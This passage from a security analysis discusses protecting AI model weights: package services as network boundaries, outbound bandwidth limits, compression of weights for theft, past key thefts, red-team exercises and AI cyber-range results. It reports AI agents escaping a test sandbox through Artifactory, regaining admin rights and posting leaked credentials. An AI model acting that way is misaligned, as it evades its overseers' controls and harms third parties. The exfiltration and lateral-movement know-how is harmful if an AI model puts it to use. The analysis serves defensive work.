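This shows that copies had been in ordinary research storage, but not that the compromised cluster or any of the 956 secrets gave access to them. The cluster supported virtual machines for training and testing, and OpenAI may well have kept weights elsewhere under separate credentials. OpenAI's silence on whether the weights were within reach is weak evidence either way. A company that had confirmed they were out of reach would have good reason to say so, but it might also prefer not to describe where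 it keeps them. OpenAI has since said that it is "further controlling access to model weights", without giving details.

### The package service as part of the boundary

One rule let sandboxes contact Artifactory, and another let Artifactory contact the internet. Neither let a sandbox contact the internet directly, but Artifactory connected to the internet in response to requests from sandboxes, so whether a sandbox could reach the internet depended on how Artifactory's code handled those requests.

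This made Artifactory an enforcement point, like a firewall, although its main job was distributing software. It handled several package formats and accepted plug-ins, so it contained much more code than a firewall needs, and any of that code might have a flaw. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) calls the arrangement "just bad design" because every agent could reach a shared component with network access.

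OpenAI's defence is that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents found flaws nobody knew about. Although no one can patch an unknown flaw, a designer can assume that one exists and work out what an intruder would gain from it. Horatau notes that web browser makers expect someone to break out of the browser's sandbox eventually, so they add other layers to limit the damage. In OpenAI's sandbox, one flaw in one service was enough for the agents to reach the internet.

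To protect such a service as it would a firewall, the company would have to remove every function it doesn't use, give each run its own login and prevent runs from storing files. A separate firewall on the service's outer side would let it contact only named registries. That should have blocked access to the website an agent opened on 8 July, but it wouldn't have closed the path completely. Many public registries allow anyone to publish, so an intruder can leave a file there and ask the service to fetch it. An intruder can also send out a little information in the name of a requested package, even if the package doesn't exist.

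The company also needs to treat a compromise of the service as a breach of the boundary. On 5 July, that would have meant keeping the tests stopped until someone had worked out everything an intruder in Artifactory could reach. The same applies to any login, monitoring or name server that a weight enclave shares with the research network.

### What the companies changed

Hugging Face fixed the way its machines open datasets, rebuilt the compromised ones, replaced credentials and tightened the rules for what may run on its clusters. The July intrusion took place over a weekend, and a serious alert now reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

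OpenAI removed Artifactory from the sandbox environment and, at first, blocked all outbound traffic from the sandbox. Its longer-term design puts two independent layers of network controls around risky workloads, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, and is meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own boundary. These workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, but they can use a service that supplies cached internet content when a task needs it, so a narrower exception remains. OpenAI had already seen agents misuse a similar service. In May, some had used a web cache to create pages on Hugging Face with other people's leaked credentials.

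### How an enclave differs from a test sandbox

OpenAI's intruders started inside the test environment, where they were allowed to run any code, and had to find a way out. Someone trying to steal model weights usually starts outside the enclave and has to get in, then get a very large file out. The environment was also built for testing models, so its failure doesn't show that OpenAI's storage for weights would fail in the same way.

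The agents also had unusual resources. JFrog estimates that the whole chain of events used 3 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour). Few human intruders could match this, though a state might, and the cost will probably fall.

A package service is still dangerous to an enclave when the intruder starts outside, because whoever controls the service can choose what the machines inside install. OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted item in Artifactory's store with one of their own, though OpenAI found no sign that any workload had run it. An intruder may also start inside, since an enclave has to run the models it protects, and a model that can execute code there starts where OpenAI's agents did. This is a good reason for the SL5 draft's rule that experiments take place outside the enclaves.

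### Other ways to supply packages

With one-way import, staff outside the enclave download, check and sign the packages. A data diode or an encrypted drive then carries them to a store inside. Enclave machines can install anything in the store, but no request from inside can cause a download. The sender can't confirm through a diode that a file has arrived, so it sends each file with its hash, perhaps several times, and the store discards damaged copies.

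This would have closed the path that OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet, whatever flaws the store's software had. A malicious package could still get in and damage a training run, especially if someone had tampered with it before the supplier signed it, as at SolarWinds.

The main drawback for researchers would be waiting. Suppose a package depends on 30 others and the store already has 28 of them. If each import takes a day, and the researcher discovers the second missing package only after installing the first, a one-minute job takes two days. The company can avoid most such delays by importing several thousand popular packages every week. But nobody can read that much code, so the company would have to rely on automatic scans for most of it.

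Another option is to put a separate copy of the package service inside the segment. If the copy fetches missing packages from an outer service, an intruder has to get through two services, and the same flaw may work on both. If packages reach the copy only by one-way import, it gives an intruder no path out. Researchers would hardly notice the difference as long as the copy was up to date, but engineers would have another service to patch.

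Even a disconnected copy can link workloads meant to be separate. On 19 July, a different OpenAI model in a separate run regained administrator rights over Artifactory using material earlier agents had left there. Each run should therefore get either a read-only copy or a fresh one that staff delete afterwards.

The company could also allow no package installation. Staff would prepare a disk image with all the necessary software, and each job would start from it with no package connection. This is the safest choice but the least flexible, because a researcher who forgets one package has to rebuild the image and start again.

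It can also distort tests. A model without its usual tools may score lower than it would elsewhere, and some tasks may become impossible. OpenAI's agents tended to look for ways out when they were stuck. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in Artifactory. Removing packages could therefore lead to more escape attempts, even though it closes the easiest route.

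OpenAI has acknowledged that its stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI did not separately quantify the effect of losing package access, which probably accounted for a small part of the delay.

In a weight enclave, a fixed image seems best for the machines that serve a finished model, because their software seldom changes and the company can test each new version as a whole. Training needs more varied software, so one-way import into a read-only store is probably worth the delay. Researchers who need a new package within the hour can try it outside the enclave first, on a small model whose theft would do little harm.

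## Getting model weights out: file size, bandwidth and spare copies

An intruder who gets into a weight enclave still has to get the weights out. OpenAI's agents downloaded a private 731 MB file from Hugging Face, but the weights of a large model can be more than a thousand times larger. Because the weights are so large, a company can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the enclave.

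### How long a copy takes

The time needed to send a file out is its size divided by the permitted rate:

time = file size / permitted rate

At one byte per parameter, a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) would fill a 1 TB file, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it over a connection limited to 1 Mbit/s (a million bits per second) would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

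Companies often store weights at lower precision, rounding each number to take up less space. Using half a byte per parameter instead of one byte halves both the file size and the transfer time.

| Rate | 1 TB | 500 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Target's average, 11 GB in two weeks | 3.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 46 days |
| Colonial's average, nearly 100 GB in two hours | 20 hours | 10 hours |
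| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |

Target's transfer rate is an observed average, and the network could probably have carried far more. The intruders had little data to send, and their malware sent it only during business hours. Colonial's intruders transferred data roughly 1,500 times as fast.

Thieves can also compress the weights before sending them out. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model to about a sixteenth of its size with little loss of ability, and calculated that such compression could shorten a theft from months to days. A company should therefore base its limit on outgoing data on a much smaller file than the one it stores.

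### A limit built into the hardware

A firewall rule can cap outbound traffic, but an intruder who controls the firewall can change the rule. The SL5 draft calls for hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even against someone with administrator rights on every machine in the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues intend it to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". They want each company to set the rate according to the model's size and the threat it faces, and they leave the figures open.

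Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says that by May 2025 the company had introduced preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth. It hoped eventually to make them low enough that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed. Such a limit can be looser than the SL5 one, but it depends on staff responding to the alarm, which Target's staff failed to do. Anthropic also found that setting limits forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect intruders.

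The draft says the SL5 limit assumes that the models are "substantially larger" than the outputs that have to leave. If they aren't, the draft calls for alternative controls but doesn't specify them.

### When the outputs are as large as the model

The assumption probably holds for an enclave where a small team trains a model and mostly needs charts and test scores. It is less likely to hold for an enclave that serves customers because, as *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* points out, the company can't set the limit below the amount of data its customers have to receive. The post estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day. The discussion below it gives rough estimates of 1 to 10 TB a day for each data centre and 1 to 10 TB for a leading model's weights. If these figures are right, a limit high enough to serve customers would let a whole model out in about a day.

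A thief who used the entire allowance would leave every customer without answers, and staff would soon notice. Someone who used one percent of a 1 TB daily allowance would need 100 days to take a 1 TB model. The limit then helps only if the company can detect a one percent change in its traffic.

Pictures and sound make the problem much worse. The table applies Brown and colleagues' estimates of a typical user's daily output to a service with a million users.

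| Output per user per day | Total per day | Time for 1 TB to leave at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 GB | 33 days |
| Text and one image | 1.5 TB | 16 hours |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 30 TB | 47 minutes |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 1,200 TB | 75 seconds |

Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the programs that generate images and voice on separate servers. The language model then sends them only text, and the company can set its limit for text alone. This doesn't work for a model that produces the images or sound itself.

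The SL5 draft suggests reducing the output before it leaves, for instance by removing the model's written reasoning and sending only the answer. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) also compress the answer with the help of a small language model. The sender and receiver both have a copy of the small model, so the sender needs very few bits for any word it would have predicted. Ordinary compression shrinks text to about a third of its size. Asking for a shorter answer first and then compressing it this way shrank it to about 3 percent. At that ratio, 1 TB of daily text becomes 30 GB, and stealing the 1 TB model takes at least 33 days instead of one. The drawbacks are that customers get terser answers and the company has to run the small model outside the enclave for every reply.

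Another experiment sent only ten bits per answer. The small model drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the large model answers them. The enclave can run its own copy of the small model to work out the questions, so only the ten replies have to leave the enclave. On problems that the small model had got wrong and a larger one had solved, this corrected 23 to 72 percent of answers on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

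Most of that gain seems to come from the extra thinking, because the small model did nearly as well on most tests when it answered its own questions. On one set of competition mathematics problems, it scored higher alone, at 10.8 percent against 6.9. The method isn't yet a substitute for sending the large model's answer.

The other half of the assumption is that models stay large. Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed upload limits in the 2024 post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, later found the idea somewhat less compelling because companies had begun to favour smaller models. But the largest models have kept growing. Elon Musk's figures, cited in the discussion under *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, are 3 trillion parameters for Grok 4 and 6 trillion for Grok 5. An upload limit therefore still suits the largest models but gives much less protection to a small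 model that is nearly as capable.

### Patient thieves, several exits and several sites

Limiting the transfer rate doesn't limit how much a thief can eventually take. At 1 Mbit/s, a thief who goes unnoticed for 93 days can copy the whole 1 TB, and the SolarWinds campaign ran for nearly two years before anyone exposed it.

If a company wants copying its weights out to take two years, by which time the model should be out of date, it needs to limit outbound traffic to about 127 kbit/s. If a thief could make the file 16 times smaller, the limit falls to about 8 kbit/s, or roughly 160 words of plain text a second shared by everyone who uses the enclave. A small research team could probably work within that limit, but a service with a million customers could not.

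An intruder can also combine the bandwidth allowed on separate exits. If five enclaves hold the same model and each allows 1 Mbit/s, an intruder in all five can take a fifth of the file from each and finish in 19 days. A single enclave with separate cables for monitoring, backup and administration has the same problem, so the company has to cap the cables' combined traffic.

Training one model at several sites conflicts more fundamentally with limiting bandwidth, because the sites regularly exchange gradients, the adjustments that each has calculated for the weights. Uncompressed gradients take up about as much space as the weights. For a 1 TB model, sending them once a day requires about 93 Mbit/s, and a link that fast can also carry out a full copy of the model every day.

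*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers capping the speed of links between groups of chips to discourage anyone from training a model across them, rather than to prevent theft. A link that takes ten hours to transfer the gradients might be slow enough to discourage training, but a ten-hour transfer time clearly wouldn't protect against theft.

Under the SL5 draft, gradients this large would have to travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across sites infeasible, and speculate that staff could carry the gradients between sites once a day. A drive big enough for the gradients can also hold the whole model, so the model's security depends on the people who carry the drive and on the encryption key.

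### Spare copies and their keys

A limit on outbound data protects only the copies of the weights stored behind it. An AI company may also have old checkpoints in research storage, backups, test copies, and lower-precision versions that are cheaper to run. A thief will prefer the useful copy with the weakest protection.

Serving customers increases the number of copies of a model's weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* infers from the regions where cloud providers offer Claude that its weights are in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. This inference about location is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how well each copy is guarded.

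The company needs a list of every copy and should delete those that nobody uses. It could also mark the copies it keeps. Brown and colleagues hid a short code in one layer of a model, with room to record where and when the copy was made. The code survived further training, though they didn't test whether someone could remove it deliberately. A mark can't prevent a theft, but the company could use it to identify which copy had leaked.

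Encrypting the spare copies helps only if the key stays secret. A typical strong key is 32 bytes long, which takes about a quarter of a millisecond to send even under a 1 Mbit/s limit. If an encrypted 1 TB backup is on the research network, an intruder can copy it in 13 minutes over a 10 Gbit/s connection and then needs only the key from the enclave, which an employee could write on a piece of paper. Changing the key afterwards doesn't help, because the stolen copy still opens with the old one.

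The encrypted copies therefore need their own boundary, and their keys, like the enclave's signing key, belong in a hardware security module. The SL5 draft calls for AI chips to have a key store that the host computer can't read. An intruder might still get the chip to decrypt the weights, but would then have to move the full file past the outbound limit.

### RSA's token secrets, 2011

RSA, a US security company, sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a changing login code. Each token shares a secret number, called a seed, with a server, and anyone who has the seed can calculate the codes. Tens of millions of people used the tokens. If a seed takes 16 bytes, the seeds for 40 million tokens fit in 640 MB. An attacker could send that much data over a connection limited to 1 Mbit/s in under an hour and a half.

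In March 2011, RSA announced that intruders had stolen data related to SecurID. According to Virus Bulletin's *RSA gives insight into anatomy of attack on its systems* (2011), the intruders emailed employees a spreadsheet supposedly containing recruitment plans, and exploited a previously unknown flaw in Adobe's Flash Player. Once they reached more valuable machines, they packed the data into password-protected archives and sent it by ordinary file transfer to a hacked server outside.

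Ten years later, two former executives said in Cybereason's *The Untold Story of the RSA Breach Part 1* that an employee had seen an unusual stream of data leaving and shut down production. By then about half the SecurID data had gone, according to *The Untold Story of the RSA Breach Part 2*. A tool that should have stopped encrypted data from leaving had let it through.

The stolen file was encrypted, so the damage depended on whether the thieves also had the key. Accounts differ on this. Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* reports that RSA was at first confident that the thieves couldn't use the data for a successful direct attack on its customers. In June, RSA confirmed that someone had used information from the theft in an attempted attack on the defence company Lockheed Martin, and it offered many customers new tokens. Dark Reading's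 *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack* reports that Lockheed said it had detected and stopped the attack.

Sam Curry, one of the two executives, says RSA concluded in October 2011 that the thieves had probably never had the key. They had attacked again in April, and RSA found evidence that they were looking for it. His account is hard to reconcile with the June statement, unless the attack on Lockheed relied on something else from the theft. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government report on a later case, says that the intruders stole the secret keys that generate the codes. Curry knew the investigation first-hand, but his account also makes RSA look better, and it remains unclear whether the thieves had the key.

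### Microsoft's signing key, 2023

The same review notes that security companies link the RSA theft to Storm-0558, a hacking group associated with the Chinese government. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558 read mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The group forged signed logins, as the SolarWinds intruders had, but with one of Microsoft's own signing keys. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had intended to retire it in 2021. A separate flaw made business email accept the key too, so it could open "essentially any Exchange Online account".

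That September, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) offered an explanation. The key belonged in an isolated production network, where staff needed background checks, dedicated accounts and hardware tokens, and could not use email or browse the web. In April 2021 a signing system there crashed and saved a copy of its memory (a crash dump). The dump should have left out the key, but a software error included it. Staff then moved the dump to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network, as they normally did, and automatic scans missed the key. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft had no logs of the theft, but called this the most probable route.

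The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that its article was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024. Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer, and still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. Its leading hypothesis was still a vaguer version of the article's explanation, that staff mistakes had let key material out of the isolated environment and the intruders had found it in the debugging environment.

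The crash dump is therefore an unproven explanation, but the risk is real, because Microsoft confirmed that its rules at the time did not prohibit staff from moving dumps out, a practice it has since banned. A crash dump from a machine in a weight enclave could contain part of the model or the key to an encrypted copy, and the engineer fixing the fault will want it on their own computer. It is safer to analyse dumps inside the enclave and let out only a short error report.

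Microsoft cancelled the stolen key on 24 June, after the State Department noticed and reported the intrusion. Replacing its keys regularly might have ended the access sooner, but Microsoft had stopped replacing keys for consumer accounts in 2021 after a major outage.

### Research insights

A thief may not need the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, July 2026) examines the theft of the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. Some of these insights fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation, and a visitor might pick one up from a screen. The report lists 44 ways to steal them. The experts consulted for the report thought methods aimed at people, such as recruiting an employee, were highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

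As with a model's architecture, too many people need such knowledge for an enclave to protect it. It can also be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months. On that trend, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs about eight times as much computing power for the same result. A thief who steals the methods still has to find chips and data and train a model, whereas stolen weights are ready to use.

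Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people or machines hold all of it. For example, a company might show the full plan for its largest training run only to the people who manage that run. Stricter versions restrict travel, remote work and conversation between colleagues, which would be a heavy burden for a research organisation. They accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights more strictly than its insights.

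## What the cases can and cannot prove about segmentation

People who cite Target or SolarWinds as a warning about protected segments are usually relying on an argument like this:

1. The internal boundaries in these cases failed.
2. The cases are typical of what happens when an intruder meets an internal boundary.
3. A weight enclave would resemble the networks involved.
4. The people who want model weights are at least as capable as those intruders.

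If all four statements were true, a company should expect its enclave to fail too. The statement about capability is probably true of the attackers who worry governments most, but the other three are only partly true.

### How many boundaries failed

| Case | Attacker | Aim | Did intruders cross an enforced internal boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Criminals | Card numbers | Testers later found no effective boundary to cross |
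| Maersk | Probably Russian military intelligence | Destruction in Ukraine | No known boundary |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Probably Russian military intelligence | A blackout | Yes, by VPN |
| Colonial Pipeline | Criminals | A ransom | No sign that anyone tried |
| SolarWinds | Russia's SVR | Spying | Yes, several |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | AI models that nobody was directing | Answers to a test | Yes, starting with a package service |

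Intruders are known to have crossed an enforced boundary in three of the six cases. No intruder is known to have tried to cross one at Target, Maersk or Colonial, so those cases can't show how often such boundaries fail.

### The boundaries that held

These cases are famous because they went badly, so three failures among them are less alarming than three in a fair sample would be. Suppose intruders try to enter protected segments at 200 companies in a year and succeed at ten. Some of the ten make the news, while the other 190 have a few rejected connections in a log and no reason to publish them. If the intruders had succeeded at 150, an author could find six famous cases just as easily. The cases therefore can't show whether the failure rate is 5 percent or 75 percent.

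Public reports do describe boundaries that held, but mostly as details of larger failures. CERT Polska reported that a heat plant's firewall had refused the attackers' logins, and OpenAI reported that its outbound controls had blocked an agent. These details were reported because the attackers had got into the plant another way and the agent then reached the internet through Artifactory.

Firms that investigate break-ins, such as Mandiant and Dragos, see many intrusions that never become famous. Their statistics are more useful than a list of disasters, but their cases are also a biased sample. If intruders had reached the control network in 30 of a firm's 100 cases, it wouldn't follow that 30 percent of such boundaries fail. A company whose firewall stopped the intruder may not have called the firm, and a company that never noticed the intruder would have had no reason to call. The figure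 would also combine companies that have strict boundaries with companies that have none.

The most capable attackers create the opposite bias. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also cites press reports, based on leaked documents, that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. Very few of those have a public case history. RAND concludes that anyone who counts only detected operations will underestimate how common and feasible advanced attacks are.

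These two biases don't cancel out, because they concern different attackers. The famous cases probably make internal boundaries look weaker than they are against criminals, but may make them look stronger than they are against a leading intelligence service. Such a service's operations seldom become public, so the lack of a confirmed theft of model weights is also weak evidence that none has happened.

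### Who broke in, and who would want weights

The criminals who broke into Target and Colonial started with a stolen password and used software that criminals could buy or rent. They wanted something they could sell or ransom quickly. Such a group can give up on a difficult victim and try an easier one. But someone who wants the weights of a leading model has only a handful of companies to choose from, so they have a reason to keep trying.

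The Russian services were more patient. They spent at least six months in the Ukrainian distributors' networks and nearly two years on the SolarWinds campaign. Even these operations may not have been a state's best effort. RAND distinguishes between the standard operations that the top countries can carry out more than 100 times a year and the few they give top priority. The SVR divided its attention among about 100 SolarWinds customers, whereas a top-priority operation could concentrate on a single AI company.

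What a case proves depends partly on the attacker's skill. Criminals breached Target with a $2,000 program, so a state could presumably breach a similar network too. A state ran the SolarWinds campaign, so its success is weak evidence about whether the same boundaries would have stopped an ordinary criminal gang. Likewise, if a boundary stops criminals, that is weak evidence that it would stop a state.

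As far as anyone knows, none of the six cases involved a dishonest employee. RAND's experts disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders were a significant one. An enclave's administrators are already on the protected side of its boundary, and these cases provide almost no evidence about them.

### How similar is an enclave?

A weight enclave would be newer, smaller and stricter than most of the networks in these cases. Nobody would read email in it, it would run a short list of programs, and the company could design it around one purpose. Thieves would also have to get a very large file out. Target's tills and the Ukrainian control rooms had at most some of these advantages.

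Past intrusions are much better evidence of how an intruder could reach model weights than of how often one would succeed. An administrator account that works on both sides of a firewall gives an intruder the same rights whether the machines behind it print invoices or store weights. This follows from how the login system works, and one well-documented case is enough to show that the danger is real. How often an intruder finds such an account depends on the company, so famous cases, however many there are, can't establish the rate for an enclave that nobody has yet attacked.

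Evidence is more useful for judging a boundary's strength if it would have been published whether or not the boundary failed, and planned tests come closest to meeting that condition.

### Three months inside a well-defended organisation

A red team is a group of testers who imitate real attackers, usually with only a few people at the target aware of the test. In advisory AA23-059A, CISA (2023) describes a test its red team ran in 2022 at the request of a large US critical infrastructure organisation with several sites. The organisation's trusted contacts told the team to try to reach two specialised servers, which CISA calls sensitive business systems, within the three-month assessment.

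The organisation was well defended from outside. The team checked more than three million internet addresses without finding an easily exploitable service, so it emailed seven employees, built a rapport with some of them and invited them to a virtual meeting. Two of the seven ran the file that the meeting page offered. The team also tried to crack the passwords of 610 service accounts by kerberoasting, which depends on weak passwords, and failed every time.

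The team used a second round of emails to take over the computer of an ordinary user who had administrator rights on a file-sharing server. That server was set to keep a login ticket for everyone who connected to it. The team made a domain controller connect, took its ticket and used it to copy the secret that protects every ticket in the domain. With that secret, which nobody had changed for more than ten years, the team could forge a login for almost any user.

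The organisation had divided its network by site, with further firewalls inside each site. The team got past these boundaries in several ways:

- Firewalls between the sites allowed file-sharing traffic to the servers that distribute software, so the team moved from one of these servers to another.
- At one site, only domain controllers could communicate across the boundary between the public and private subnets. The team took over a domain controller on each side.
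- The software that manages employees' devices could run programs on the computers of people who administered the sensitive systems. The team gave itself administrator rights in that software's database and used it to take over three of those computers.

The team never got into either of the two target servers. It had a stolen password to use on the way to one, but ran into a prompt for a second authentication factor. On the way to the other, it found a computer where an administrator had an open connection to a jump host. Documents on that computer listed a block of public cloud addresses that the organisation trusted. Anyone could rent an address in that block from the cloud provider, so the team rented one. It planned to send traffic through that address and into the open connection, but ran out of time for this phase.

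CISA lists the separate networks around the sensitive systems among the organisation's strengths, and they deserve some credit. The team had taken over the login directory and still hadn't reached its targets. But it thought its plan for the first server was viable, and it had no time to look for a way around the second authentication factor. An intruder with an extra year would probably have reached at least one of those targets.

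The delay would have been much more valuable if the organisation had used it to catch the team. The organisation never detected the team while the team was trying to stay hidden. The team then staged 13 events meant to attract attention, such as scanning the network, creating a domain administrator and sending 1 GB of mock sensitive data to an outside system. Ten of them, including the data transfer, produced no reported reaction. A thief could send out a large model's weights in many 1 GB pieces.

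The exercise tested a single organisation. It had volunteered, it tested itself regularly and CISA judged its security mature, so an average company might have done worse. A new weight enclave shouldn't contain a ten-year-old secret, although it could easily acquire neglected settings of its own. The exercise is still better evidence than a famous breach in one important respect, because the organisation chose the targets before anyone knew whether the team would reach them.

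Verizon's consultants had found almost no internal limits at Target, so the two tests cover networks with very different levels of internal restriction. In both organisations, though, the outside of the network was much harder to break than the inside.

### RAND's scores from 2024

In a 2024 study, RAND tried to estimate more directly what attackers can do. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights and consulted experts on how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Feasibility is scored from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

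Digital access to an air-gapped network scored 1 for the weakest attackers and 4 for the strongest. "Expanding illegitimate access", which includes gaining higher rights after a first break-in, scored 5 for organised criminals and every class above them.

A top state's scores of 5 without an air gap and 4 against one assume different victims, so the difference between them doesn't show how much an air gap reduces the state's chances. The 5 assumes RAND's default victim, an average technology company with only the most widely available protections, such as multifactor authentication, commercial security software and basic staff training. The 4 assumes a network that has an air gap, because when a method is aimed at a particular defence, RAND assumes that the victim has that defence. The 5 is a reasonable guide to a connected research network, but probably too pessimistic for a strict enclave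 inside it.

A score is roughly the likelihood that a single operation by the most capable attacker in the class will succeed. The operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. Because the score covers only one operation, a low score is less reassuring when there are many attackers. If each operation had a 10 percent chance and ten groups tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65 percent.

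The scores summarise informed opinion, and RAND calls them a conceptual "center of mass" rather than a calculated average. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and they agreed less about state attackers than about weaker ones. The scores have some selection bias too, because RAND looked for a real attack to support each method on its list. Where it couldn't find one, it relied on experts' testimony or their judgement that the method was likely.

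RAND also warned that feasibility could change substantially over time. The scores for weaker attackers are the most likely to be out of date, because AI models can now do much of the skilled work that such attackers once could not do themselves.

### Has crossing a boundary become cheaper?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. In AISI's comparison of seven models, the average number of steps completed with a budget of 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent and required no particular skill from the person running the model.

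Progress sped up in the following months. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In later tests, Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts. It also completed a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

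These results provide little evidence about strict boundaries. The networks contained deliberate weaknesses, and the models began with access to the network. AISI acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this network had stronger controls and no planted route through it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

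Zero Energy is the closest published equivalent of an enclave on a connected network. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate Active Directory systems for the corporate, management and research networks. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, and internal traffic is signed or encrypted. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to obtain the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

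The result is evidence that a separate login directory is not enough. It is weaker evidence about restricting connections, because a mistake in the range's router effectively left much of the network boundary open from the start. The models could forge connections that seemed to come from inside, and so reach the protected services and domain controllers without first taking over the machines in between. However, specialists had spent months on this network and still misconfigured a router, and the same could easily happen at an AI company.

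Zorz lists several other limits. The range used software patches from before September 2026, and AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation. The goal was also narrow, a scrambled Windows password only 16 bytes long, so the test doesn't show whether the models could have got a terabyte of weights past an outbound limit.

Even with these limits, the cost of skilled work inside a network has clearly fallen. At $168 a run, 100 attempts would cost $16,800. This matters more to a criminal group that couldn't previously afford specialists and tools than to a leading intelligence service that already has them. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that such progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

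AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, so a criminal using the public version would not get the same results. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download, but in 2025 these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in AISI's internal tests. AISI later found a smaller gap, though it cautioned that this didn't predict how soon open-weight models would match the jump that began with Mythos Preview.

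AI models still have clear limits as attackers. The security firm Irregular tests models on real software and hardware as well as on simulated attacks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59 percent on one set of attack scenarios, up from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any of the challenges in the hardest category, "Elite".

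### What defenders change

Zero Energy had automated security software on its machines, but no security team and no AI system responding to incidents. A real company could cut off an intruder halfway through a 15-hour attack. In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that useful tests now probably need defenders who can detect and counter the attack, even though such tests cost more and depend on the defenders' skill.

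Some early evidence suggests that active defence helps. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an AI attacker on two simulated networks, one of which was a company network of about 20 machines in seven segments. The attacker compromised both networks when nobody defended them. Alias Robotics' blog post *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, which appears to describe the same experiments, reports that an automated defender, which closed ports and changed rules during the attack, cut the attacker's success rate to between 0 and 55 percent. Alias Robotics promotes automated defence, and the range is too wide to support a forecast for any particular network. But segmentation gives such a defender more options, because it can close the connections between segments.

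A company can't assume that its own staff would do as well. The organisation CISA tested had a security team, monitoring tools and a good record, but still missed most of the events the testers staged to get its attention. A simulation without defenders may therefore be more realistic than it looks for a company that hasn't tested how quickly its defenders notice an intruder and cut the links.
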